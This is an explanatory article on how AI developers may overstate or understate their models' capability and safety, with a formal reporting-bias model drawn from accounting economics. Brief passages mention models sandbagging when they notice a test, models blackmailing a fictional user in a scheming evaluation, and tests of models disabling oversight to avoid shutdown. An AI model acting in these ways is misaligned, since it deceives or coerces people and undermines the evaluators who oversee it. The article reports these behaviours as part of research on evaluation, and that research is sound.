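# Misreporting of Capability and Safety by AI Developers

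## What developers report, and how a report can be wrong

Misreporting by an AI developer is a deliberate gap between what the developer tells outsiders about its systems and what is true of them. A system's true state is its actual level of capability or safety, and its reported state is the level the developer announces. Outsiders can rarely compare the two. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the models and decide what to publish about them. They also still do much of the safety testing in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. But the reported state can differ from the true one without any deceit, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in distinguishing those cases from misreporting.

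### The documents and their readers

When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores and a system card. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs, with a rule for marking the answers. The table compares the new model's scores with those of older models and competitors. The system card is a much longer document that contains the developer's test results and its judgements about risk. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that these documents draw on tests of what a system can do, tests for problematic behaviour, and checks on the company's own safety protocols.

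Developers issue risk reports on a regular schedule and need not wait for a launch. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises one every three to six months, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover frontier models (the most capable ones), also call for developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that these laws give developers considerable freedom over what to include in the reports.

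With each new model, developers also have to state whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a law or the company's own policy requires extra safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, the kind of policy that typically contains such thresholds. Developers use a lot of judgement to reach what looks like a yes-or-no answer. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Zvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher test score would have changed the answer.

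Some disclosures fit none of these headings. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and that it set out how it would handle such disclosures from then on. A company that wants to sell shares must also tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

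Readers of these reports want different things. Customers want to know which model will do their work. Investors want both growth and fair warning of risks, which is awkward because, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out, the value of such a company depends on the spread of a technology that its own makers acknowledge could cause worldwide harm. Rivals look for signs of how far ahead a developer is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a developer disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, competitors might feel they had to speed up too. Rivals can also check each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

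Regulators rely on the same numbers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act and the British government's testing regime both depend, at some level, on benchmark results being valid measures of what a system can do. Employees can compare their company's public claims with some inside knowledge. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

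Developers can report different information to different audiences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give details of training only to governments, and share risk assessments and incidents more widely, with other developers and independent experts. A similar arrangement now exists in practice. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, and that it has therefore begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A claim that misleads the public may therefore not mislead the regulator.

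### Capability, safety and the race

Capability is what a model can do when someone elicits its best performance. Safety is how likely the model is to cause harm and how well the developer's safeguards stop it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) likewise describes a safety test as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, given a particular input, rather than specific abilities. For example, a capability test might check whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, while a propensity test might check whether it disables oversight to avoid being shut down, an example from O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*.

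A model's capability does not determine its safety. A very capable model may behave well, and a weak one may give dangerous medical advice. The two are still related, because developers use tests of dangerous capability as evidence about safety. A low score on a bioweapons test is reassuring, while a high one is a reason for more safeguards. Neither capability nor safety has a natural unit. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", by the company's own account it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

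An AI race is a competition that rewards being first and in which attention to safety slows developers down. *Unmitigated?* (2026) defines the risk similarly, as developers or states rushing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage and becoming more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems. A developer that spends two months on extra tests loses two months to any competitor that skips them. If most of the prize goes to whoever arrives first, each developer has a reason to skip the tests, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested. A model of the race by The Anh Han and colleagues, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), assumes that safe developers incur a cost c > 0 and that unsafe developers move faster. These assumptions don't establish how large c is in reality, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats the belief that oversight slows development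 prohibitively as an assumption, not a finding.

### Five sources of a gap

Suppose a model would solve 70 per cent of all tasks of some kind, and its developer publishes a different number, or none.

A developer might publish a score of 75 per cent because of sampling noise, meaning that the model happened to do well on that test. If the true success rate is 70 per cent, a test of 100 independent questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so a score of 75 is unremarkable. On 1,000 questions the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and a score of 75 would be surprising. Regulators face this problem as much as customers do, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) accounts for it in a theory of how to write rules when the evidence of compliance comes from finite samples.

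A developer might publish a score of 55 for a model that can do better, because the testers gave it a single attempt and no software tools. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance in a test, and too little of it makes the model look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on multi-step tasks, where changes in elicitation moved the results much more than changes from one model version to the next. It concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation details is really a claim about a test configuration. That seems right, and it means that many headline numbers are not valid capability claims.

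A published score of 80 could come from a favourable choice of test or settings. For example, the developer might have run four benchmarks and published only the two that went well. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that results can change even with small decisions, such as whether to use multiple-choice or open questions, or how to order the answer options. The choice of measure matters even more for safety. Ryan gives the case of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do very well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to help a person in crisis. Wording can also mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, objects to claims that a model scores "above human average" when the developer does not define the expertise of the humans in the comparison.

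A developer can also withhold a true result by leaving it out or delaying its publication. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. During those six weeks, anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated the company's capabilities, even if everything Anthropic said was true. Delaney and colleagues put the equivalent period for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months.

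Finally, a developer can knowingly make a false statement, such as reporting a figure of 90 when it knows the figure is 70, or describing a test it never ran. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted 283 recorded failures of AI products from 2012 to 2021 and gave "Falsified or Overstated Capabilities" its own category. Their examples of failing products include tenant screening and benefit fraud detection, so the category is evidence that sellers of AI have made such claims, but not of how often the makers of frontier models do.

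Sampling noise is not deliberate, unless the developer repeats the test and reports only the luckiest run, which is a favourable choice. A false statement is deliberate if the developer knew it was false. Cases in between depend on the reason. A tight deadline and an instruction not to try too hard can produce exactly the same low score. A flattering test setting may be the industry's habit, or someone may have picked it to gain ten points. Withholding is nearly always a deliberate act, but it need not aim to mislead and it doesn't add a false number, so it is better to treat it separately from misreporting. If we model a report as the true state plus a deliberate shift plus an unintended error, the deliberate shift includes only what someone did to create a gap between the report and the true state.

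Readers outside the company see only the published report, not the discarded runs, earlier drafts and messages between colleagues that would reveal a motive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found that they varied considerably in what they included. It suggests that developers may leave out elicitation details to avoid helping attackers or because the details are commercially valuable, and that other items may be missing because nobody thought them important at the time. These explanations are plausible, but they don't rule out that the omissions were also convenient for the developers.

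A retraction doesn't show whether the original misreport was deliberate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic blamed a set of hacking incidents on a misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals in its model. The company may have spun its first account, or it may have believed it. A series of errors that all favour the developer is somewhat better evidence of deliberate misreporting, since random errors would go in both directions, but wishful testing would produce the same pattern.

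Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 makes them publish frameworks that regulators can use as a written record if a claim later turns out to be false. But they concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check them. This concession seems to outweigh the reassurance, because a written record deters misreporting only if the truth is likely to come out some other way.

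### Over and under, for capability and for safety

A gap also has a direction, and since capability and safety are separate scales there are four cases.

| | Overstated | Understated |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | The model looks stronger than it is. *Example: the launch table omits the benchmarks that went badly.* | The model looks weaker than it is. *Example: a hacking test without tools puts it below a threshold.* |
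| **Safety** | The model looks less harmful than it is. *Example: a test counts refusals on the first message and ignores what happens by the fifth.* | The model looks more harmful than it is. *Example: a developer presents behaviour from a contrived scenario as typical.* |

The familiar complaint is that developers overstate what their models can do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) suggests that economic and political motives may lie behind the overselling of benchmark results. On safety, the post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger in what it tells investors, despite 93 pages of risk factors.

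Developers are sometimes accused of making their own products look worse than they are. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, dismissed tests for scheming (whether a model secretly pursues aims its makers do not want) as designed to grab headlines. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the experiment he was referring to, in which Anthropic's researchers closed off one option after another until models blackmailed a fictional user. The study's lead author defended a deliberately shocking demonstration as a way to educate people about the risks. According to Transformer, much of the exaggeration came from press coverage that failed to stress how hard the researchers had worked to get the result, so it would be unfair to blame the developer for all of it.

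A single test score can misreport both capability and safety. If a developer under-tests a model's skill with pathogens, the low score understates the model's capability. It also overstates the model's safety, because it then serves as evidence that the model needs no extra safeguards.

In all four cases the developer is the one who misleads, even when the model underperforms because it was instructed to. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report. A model may also notice that it is being tested and hold back without its developer's knowledge, which O'Brien calls sandbagging. A developer that publishes the resulting score reports a false result in good faith.

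## A model of reports with a deliberate misreporting term

A developer's report is the sum of the truth, the deliberate shift and the unintended error:

r = x + d·m + e

Here r is the reported state and x is the true state, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The misreporting intensity m is the size of the deliberate gap, d is its direction (+1 for overstating, −1 for understating), and e is the measurement error. If a model's true score is 60, its developer adds 4 points, and measurement error adds another 3, the reported score is 67. An honest developer whose model has the same true score also reports 67 if measurement error adds 7 points. Someone who later learns both true scores can tell that each report was 7 points too high, but not that one of the developers cheated.

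Capability and safety each have their own version of the equation:

r_C = x_C + d_C·m_C + e_C

r_S = x_S + d_S·m_S + e_S

The two deliberate terms can have opposite signs. For example, a developer that under-tests a model's hacking skills understates its capability (d_C = −1) and overstates its safety (d_S = +1). The algebra is the same for both terms, so one version without subscripts covers both.

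The unintended errors may not cancel out. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a dangerous-capability test as an estimate of the lower bound of what a system can do, which would make e negative on average. Leaderboards can make e positive on average. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which each developer's published score is the highest of all its noisy measurements so far. With five measurements and a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 5 points, that rule alone adds nearly 6 points on average. A developer has done nothing wrong when a leaderboard keeps its best result by rule, unlike when it picks out its luckiest run itself. In the worked example below, e averages zero.

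### Where the equation comes from

No published model of an AI race appears to have a parameter for how much developers misreport. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the standard game, in which developers choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions, and with some probability outsiders find out who doesn't and refuse their products. The game doesn't include any reporting. *LLM eBay* (2026), a study of a marketplace for fine-tuned language models (models adapted to a particular task or style), includes a "gaming intensity", but its sellers aren't in a race. The equation above is therefore an illustration that borrows from economists' work on biased reporting. Much of that work is about company accounts, where managers, like AI developers, know more than their readers and can profit from flattering figures.

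Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, studied managers who care about today's share price. They can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by cutting back on client service, and investors cannot see them do it. Investors expect some of this and subtract it, so they are not fooled, but the managers inflate earnings anyway. Stein found that managers inflate more when they care more about the current share price, and when investors put more weight on current earnings in forecasting future ones. Strictly speaking, these managers don't lie, since the earnings are real and the company pays for them later. A developer that sacrifices general usefulness by training hard for a famous benchmark looks rather similar.

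Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) dropped the assumption that investors know what managers stand to gain. Nguyen (2015) works through their model in the lecture slides *Reporting Bias*. The manager incurs a penalty that rises with the square of the bias. Investors know only the average and spread of managers' incentives, so they can subtract the average bias from a report but not the particular manager's bias. The example below uses the same model with different notation.

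*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender that can lie but loses more the further its claim is from the truth. The sender knows its own quality and wants the receiver to think it higher. Its losses may come from penalties after random audits, the work of falsifying the numbers, and a dislike of lying. In the outcomes Kartik studied, almost every sender claims to be better than it is. Claims come close to the truth when the losses from lying are very large, but when they are close to zero, most senders make the highest claims available and the receiver learns little from them.

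### How far a developer goes

Suppose that before a report comes out, the reader expects the developer's true state to be about 50, with a variance of 100. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical developer is about 10 points away from 50.) The test has an error variance of 25. The reader's best estimate after seeing the report is then

belief = 50 + λ(r − 50), where λ = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

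The weight λ is below 1 because a high score is partly luck. A report of 60 moves the belief from 50 to 58.

The developer gains β for each point by which the reader's belief rises. Investment, sales and regulation all affect β, and for some developers it is negative, for reasons that belong to the next section. Misreporting by m points costs the developer (k/2)m², so a little shading is cheap and a big lie is expensive. The net gain from overstating is

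λβm − (k/2)m²

One more point of misreporting brings in λβ and costs km. The developer stops where the two are equal, at

m = λβ/k

With β = 10 and k = 2, m = 0.8 × 10 / 2 = 4. By overstating by 4 points, the developer gains 32 and loses 16, for a net gain of 16. The net gain would be 24 − 9 = 15 at 3 points and 40 − 25 = 15 at 5 points, so 4 is the best choice. If β is −10, the developer understates by 4 points.

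The true state x does not appear in the formula for m, so a strong developer and a weak one with the same incentives add the same 4 points. A developer with only a vague idea of its own true state would add them too.

The weight λ does appear in the formula, so a more accurate test leads to more inflation, because a more believable report is more worth distorting. If the test had no error, λ would be 1 and the developer would add 5 points. If the error variance were 100, λ would be 0.5 and it would add only 2.5. Nguyen lists the same effect for company earnings. Accurate tests are still worth having, because a reader who knows about the extra inflation can subtract it but cannot subtract random noise. The formula also implies that a little-known developer has more to gain from inflating than a familiar one. If the variance of the reader's initial uncertainty were 400 instead of 100, λ would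 be about 0.94 and m about 4.7.

The cost k may depend on the direction of misreporting. According to *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026), a capable AI agent can imitate a less capable one, but a less capable agent can't necessarily fake abilities it lacks. Developers, too, can probably understate more easily than they can overstate. Customers can try a public model and find that it falls short of the claims, whereas a developer that understates can always say its testers didn't manage to get more out of the model. If k were only 0.5 for understating, a developer with β = −10 would understate by 16 points, four times as much as a developer with β = 10 would overstate.

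An audit changes the sum. Suppose an auditor checks the report with probability p and fines the developer F for every point of deliberate misreporting. The expected fine is pFm, and the best choice becomes

m = (λβ − pF)/k, or zero if that is negative

With p = 0.2 and F = 15, each point of misreporting carries an expected fine of 3, and m falls from 4 to (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. m reaches zero when pF reaches λβ = 8, so with the same fine the auditor would have to check about 53 per cent of reports. With a fine of 40 per point, checking 20 per cent would be enough.

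This version of an audit assumes that the auditor can see m itself. A real auditor would be more likely to see only the whole gap between report and truth, d·m + e. Since e has a standard deviation of 5 points here, an honest developer's report will often be off by more than the 2.5 points that the dishonest one added. Fining every gap would therefore punish honest developers for random error, while fining only large gaps would leave small lies unpunished. A later section covers how auditors and courts deal with this in practice.

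### Naive and informed readers

A naive reader allows for noise in the report but not for deliberate misreporting. Suppose the true state is 60, there is no audit, and the test happens to be exactly right. If the developer reports 64, the reader's belief becomes 50 + 0.8 × 14 = 61.2, whereas an honest report would have produced 58. The 4-point misreport raises the belief by only λm, or 3.2 points, because the reader allows for noise by moving only 80% of the way from 50 to the reported value.

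An informed reader knows β, k and λ, and so can work out that the developer has added 4 points. The reader subtracts these from the reported 64 to get 60, and arrives at an estimate of 58. The lie has not raised the reader's estimate, but it has still reduced the developer's payoff by 16.

The developer is still better off inflating, even though the reader corrects for it. If it sends an honest 60, the same reader subtracts 4 points from that too and arrives at 54.8. The developer would save the 16 it loses by inflating, but it would give up 3.2 points of belief worth 10 each, or 32. Stein's managers are in the same position, and he calls them "trapped" and compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer that developers report honestly and readers believe them, but once readers believe them, each developer has a reason to inflate.

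Developers can therefore inflate their reports even when readers are not fooled, so having sophisticated readers is not evidence that developers are honest. Analysts who routinely discount benchmark scores do so because they expect inflation, and a developer that knows about the discount may inflate its scores just to keep its model from being underrated.

An honest developer could escape only by convincing the reader that its k is unusually high or its β unusually low. To do that, the developer would have to make lying worse for itself, such as by giving outsiders enough access to catch it lying. A promise would not be enough, because dishonest developers can make the same promise.

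### When readers do not know the incentive

The informed reader above could correct for the lie because all developers had the same β. In reality β may differ, since one developer may be about to raise money while another is trying to avoid attention. Suppose there is no audit and β still averages 10, but varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20. If β follows a bell curve, roughly 31 per cent of developers have a negative β and understate.

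The deliberate term now behaves like extra noise. Each developer shifts its report by λβ/k, and with k = 2 the variance of that shift is λ² × 400/4 = 100λ². The reader has to allow for it on top of the test's own error of 25, so

λ = 100 / (125 + 100λ²)

λ appears on both sides because the two affect each other. The more readers trust reports, the more developers distort them, and the more developers distort them, the less they deserve trust. The two balance at λ ≈ 0.61. (As a check, 100λ² is then about 38, and 100 divided by 163 is about 0.61.) The variance of the reader's error is 100 × (1 − λ), which rises from 20 to about 39.

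| Developers' incentives | Reader | λ | Average inflation | Reader's average error | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | Naive | 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Same for all | Knows them | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0 | 20 |
| Vary | Naive | 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 61 |
| Vary | Knows only the average and spread | 0.61 | 3.1 | 0 | 39 |

Average inflation falls in the last row, from 4 points to about 3.1, even though readers are worse informed. Readers who are unsure about a developer's motives react less to its report, so the developer gains less from each point of misreporting. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) likewise argues that the bias in accounts is larger when investors are less uncertain about managers' incentives. The average size of the bias is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

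Misreporting can also make rankings wrong when developers' incentives differ. If every developer adds 4 points, even a naive reader ranks them correctly, apart from noise. But suppose two developers have true states of 60 and 55. The first has no incentive to misreport in either direction and reports 60, while the second has a β of 30 and reports about 64. A reader who subtracts the average inflation from both reports still ranks the second developer higher.

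Not knowing the direction of a developer's misreporting is worse than not knowing its size. A reader who knows that developers inflate their results by 3 points on average will subtract 3 points from every report. If a developer instead understated its result by 3 points, this correction doubles the error. This matters most for tests of dangerous capability, where a developer may want the same result to look high to customers and low to a regulator.

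Developers as a group can benefit from being able to misreport in this case. According to Nguyen, managers in Fischer and Verrecchia's model gain on average from being able to bias their reports if the spread of incentives is larger than the average incentive. In the example, the spread is 20 and the average is 10, and developers gain about 28 on average. When everyone knew β, each developer lost 16 from being able to misreport. Developers whose incentives are known to readers should therefore welcome rules that stop everyone from misreporting, while those whose incentives are hidden may not.

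There is some evidence for the central mechanism, though it comes from accounting rather than AI. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which investors who know a manager's incentives only imprecisely cannot work out the bias in a report and correct for it, so the manager can add noise to the report. *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* (Zheng and Zou, 2017) tested this prediction using 2006 rules that forced companies to disclose executive pay, which told investors more about what managers stood to gain. Investors then reacted more strongly to the earnings reports of the affected companies than to those of a comparison group, with most of the effect coming from profitable companies. Readers of system cards may not behave like stock markets, but the study suggests that a reported number is more useful when readers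 know what the reporter stands to gain from it.

Misreporting does lasting damage when its size or direction is unknown, because readers can't correct for a motive they don't know. Uniform inflation makes the naive reader lose 3.2 points, but only until the reader learns that all developers inflate their reports. In the model, readers who correct for this shared habit recover everything they would have learned from honest reports.

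### Constant and proportional shifts

Adding the same m whatever the truth is convenient for the algebra but not always realistic. In *LLM eBay*, dishonest sellers misdescribe the style of their models so as to resemble what a randomly chosen buyer wants. Their report is a mixture:

report = (1 − g) × truth + g × target

where g, the gaming intensity, lies between 0 and 1. (The study applies this to a list of numbers that describe a style, and then rescales the list, but the idea carries over to a single score.) The gap between report and truth is g × (target − truth), so it is large for a seller far from the target and disappears for one already there.

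Suppose the target is a score of 90, perhaps because the leading competitor has 90, and g is 0.2. Under the mixture, a developer whose model has a true score of 50 reports 58, and one whose model has a true score of 80 reports 82, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. With the additive term of 4 points, they would report 54 and 84, and the gap would stay at 30. If both inflated their scores by 10 per cent, they would report 55 and 88, and the gap would grow to 33.

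A reader who knows both g and the target can reverse the mixture, just as one who knows m can subtract it. A reader who wrongly assumes an additive shift will overrate the weak developer and underrate the strong one, and subtracting any single constant won't correct both. Comparing reports with independent results for both weak and strong models would help show which form fits better, because the gap stays the same across models only if the shift is additive.

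*LLM eBay* also models deterrence differently. As the incentive against misreporting strengthens, g shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. With the study's default settings, raising the strength of the incentive from 0 to 1 cuts gaming to about 14 per cent of its starting level. In the formula m = (λβ − pF)/k, by contrast, a large enough expected fine stops misreporting entirely. The simulation assumes the exponential form rather than deriving it from the sellers' choices, so it isn't evidence that some cheating always survives. Still, a regulator would be unwise to count on a fine to stop all misreporting, because that result depends on developers knowing p and F and calculating correctly.

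### False statements and silence

A developer can leave readers with the wrong belief without publishing a false number. Suppose it tests a model and gets a 40. If it publishes the result, the reader's belief falls from 50 to 42. If it says nothing and the reader doesn't notice, the belief stays at 50. By staying silent, the developer keeps the reader's belief 8 points higher, the same gain it would have got from a false report of 50, and no one can fine it for a false statement. The equation can't describe this case because there is no r.

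Delaying a report has a similar but temporary effect, as in the six weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models an AI race, assumes that others can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

Economists have a well-known argument that a sender who can keep quiet but cannot lie should not be able to hide bad results by staying silent. It goes back to Grossman and to Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose a developer's test result is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. If nobody published, readers would assume the average, 70, so developers with an 80 or a 90 would do better to publish. Readers would therefore take silence to mean 50, 60 or 70, which averages 60, and the developer with a 70 would want to publish too. Silence would then mean 50 or 60, which averages 55, so the developer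 with a 60 would also publish. Only the developer with a 50 gains nothing by publishing, so readers can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Kartik extended the argument to senders who can also lie but lose something by doing so. In the outcome he describes, readers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, so senders speak and exaggerate. Readers treat a sender who claims only that its quality lies in some range as though it had claimed the bottom of the range. By that logic, a developer that announces a score "above 60" should expect readers to treat that as a claim of 60.

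The argument depends on conditions that AI developers often do not meet. One is that readers know the developer has a result to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling fails when readers are unsure what the sender knows. Suppose, in the five-score example, that there is an even chance the developer never ran the test. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and readers estimate that a silent developer would score about 66. Developers with scores of 70 or more publish, but those with 50 or 60 stay silent because readers then overestimate them. Outsiders can rarely tell which tests a developer has run, so this seems a serious obstacle.

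Kartik notes that every sender must also be able to prove its true quality. A developer with a good safety result may not be able to prove it without giving outsiders access to the model, and publishing some details could help attackers. If publishing is costly or risky for reasons other than a bad result, a developer with a good result may also stay silent, so readers have less reason to assume the worst when a developer doesn't publish.

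Readers also need to know which results a developer would want to hide. In the example, everyone wanted a high score. If a developer might instead want to look weak to stay below a capability threshold, the missing result could be embarrassingly low or alarmingly high, and readers can learn very little from its absence. This is the same problem of unknown direction, except that there is no false number to correct.

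Finally, someone has to notice that a result is missing. A reader who sees twelve benchmarks in a launch table would have to think of a thirteenth that was left out. A rule that lists the results every developer must publish solves much of this problem, because a gap in a fixed list is easy to see and has fewer innocent explanations.

### What the model leaves out

Benchmark scores have a maximum, so a developer whose model truly scores 98 per cent has no room to add 4 points. Kartik shows that such a limit always hides some information, however large the penalty for lying. Weaker senders can still be told apart by their claims, but the best ones cluster at the highest claims, and an informed reader can't separate them by subtracting the exaggeration. On a benchmark that most leading models have nearly solved, reports may be least informative about the developers that readers most want to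 compare.

The reader in the example adjusts a belief gradually, but readers often face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a release. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies that situation. Suppose a regulator will allow a release if safety is at least 70. In the paper's least informative outcome, developers whose true safety is far from the threshold report it truthfully, while those in a band around it, say from 64 to 76, all report 76. Even a developer at 72, which deserves permission, exaggerates, because the regulator would suspect that an honest report of 72 came from a developer at 66. Misreporting near a capability threshold may therefore look quite different from a steady 4 points, and an auditor would do well to look hardest at reports that clear the threshold by a moderate margin.

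The example also has a single source. Sanesi and Vaccari add a second source with the opposite bias, such as a competitor or critic who comments on a developer's claims. The reader makes better decisions if the second source faces a high enough cost of misreporting. Otherwise, the second source can add distortions of its own.

The model also leaves out time. The developer reports once, so it has no reputation to protect, and readers never compare an old claim with what later happened. A higher k can partly account for this, since a developer with a reputation loses more by lying, but a fixed k can't show a developer building trust with honest reports in order to exploit it with one big lie. Competitors don't respond either. The model treats β as a fixed number, but in a race one developer's report changes what the others do, and so changes the value of its own next report.

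Even if the equation were exactly right, someone would have to estimate m. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, address this problem for American health insurers, which receive more public money for sicker patients and so have a reason to exaggerate diagnoses. Their method relies on real illnesses having further consequences that invented ones lack. Suppose that, in honest records, patients with a certain diagnosis receive 1,000 dollars more treatment a year than patients without it. If the difference at one insurer is only 700 dollars, and the two groups are otherwise alike, about 30 per cent of that insurer's diagnoses of the condition are false.

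A similar test for AI would ask whether a higher reported score still goes with better work for users, as it did when the scores were honest. This requires honest records for comparison, which are hard to get for AI. Zapzalka and colleagues can use claims from traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance, where there is no incentive to exaggerate. AI developers nearly always have something to gain from the scores they publish. Internal results from before a launch might serve as the comparison, but the developer holds them.

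## When a firm gains by overstating and when by understating

A developer's incentive to misreport depends on who is reading. An investor who believes a model is stronger may pay more for the developer's shares, so β, the developer's gain from each one-point rise in the reader's estimate of the model's strength, is positive. A regulator with the same belief may demand extra safeguards, which makes β negative. The same developer can therefore want to overstate a test result to investors and understate it to regulators.

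### Customers, investors and staff

Most people who buy, invest in or build AI systems prefer capable ones. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, a lab that beats the previous best score on a prominent benchmark gains recognition, downloads, citations and trust, and can use the score in its marketing. A high score presumably helps with hiring too, since many researchers want to work on the leading model.

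*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) puts more weight on funding. Investors have plenty of money for AI but expect quick returns, so developers gain by exaggerating how fast and original their work is and by saying less about safety and reliability. Thais gives two examples from the 2010s. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, to use the result in its marketing. Amazon's sales material misrepresented how police could use its facial recognition software.

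Customers also care about safety when they have to deal with the failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a provider that sells other firms access to its model. These firms bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for a safer model, and competition between them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. But if the firms have only the provider's word for how safe the model is, the provider can get the same higher price by overstating the model's safety as by improving it.

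Some harms fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, which harm the people depicted without their consent. Customers have little reason to pay for safeguards against such harms, so the developer's reason to look safe comes from the public and regulators. A developer racing its competitors launches early and also gains a reputation for care if it describes a short round of tests as thorough.

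### Regulators and the threshold

A developer can understate what its model can do to avoid duties that apply above a capability threshold. Suppose a law requires safeguards from any developer that reports more than 70 on a test of hacking skill, and avoiding the safeguards is worth 9 to the developer. With k = 2, misreporting by m points costs (k/2)m² = m². A developer with a true level of 72 can report 70 at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 5. If the true level is 73, the cost is 9 and the developer breaks even. If it is 74, the cost would be 16, so the developer reports honestly and accepts the safeguards. The weight λ does not affect the result because the safeguards depend on the report, not on anyone's belief.

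Reports therefore cluster at the line. If 100 developers had true levels spread evenly between 60 and 80, about 15 of them would lower their reports to exactly 70, and nobody would report anything between 70 and 73. Noise in the tests would blur this pattern. A heavier burden widens the band slowly, because we assume, as Kartik does, that each further point of a lie costs more than the last. If avoiding the safeguards were worth 36 instead of 9, four times as much, the band would only double in width, and developers up to 6 points above the line would understate.

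Readers cannot tell from a cluster at the line whether developers overstated or understated. Suppose the same developers also gain 8 for each point they add to their reports, because investors read them too (λβ = 0.8 × 10). Without the threshold, each would overstate by 4 points. With it, a developer whose true level is 68 does better to report 70 than 72, because the last 2 points would add only 4 to its net gain and trigger safeguards that cost it 9. All developers with true levels from 66 to 69 report 70. The published numbers show the same cluster at 70 and the same gap up to 73 as before, but this time the developers in the cluster have overstated.

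A regulator who knows that developers only understate could set the legal line at 67. Developers with true levels up to 70 would then report 67 and avoid the safeguards, which would apply only to those above 70, as the regulator intended. This works only if every developer is willing to understate. An honest developer at 68 would have to adopt safeguards meant for more dangerous models.

### One report for two audiences

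Suppose that, with no threshold this time, a developer gains 10 from investors' reaction for each point of capability they believe it has, and loses 14 from regulators' reaction for each point they believe it has. If it could report to each privately, it would overstate to investors by 0.8 × 10 / 2 = 4 points and understate to regulators by 0.8 × 14 / 2 = 5.6 points. If it has to publish one report for both, it loses a net 4 per point, so it understates by 0.8 × 4 / 2 = 1.6 points.

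| Readers of the report | Value of each believed point | Deliberate bias | Net gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors only | +10 | +4 | 16 |
| Regulators only | −14 | −5.6 | 31.4 |
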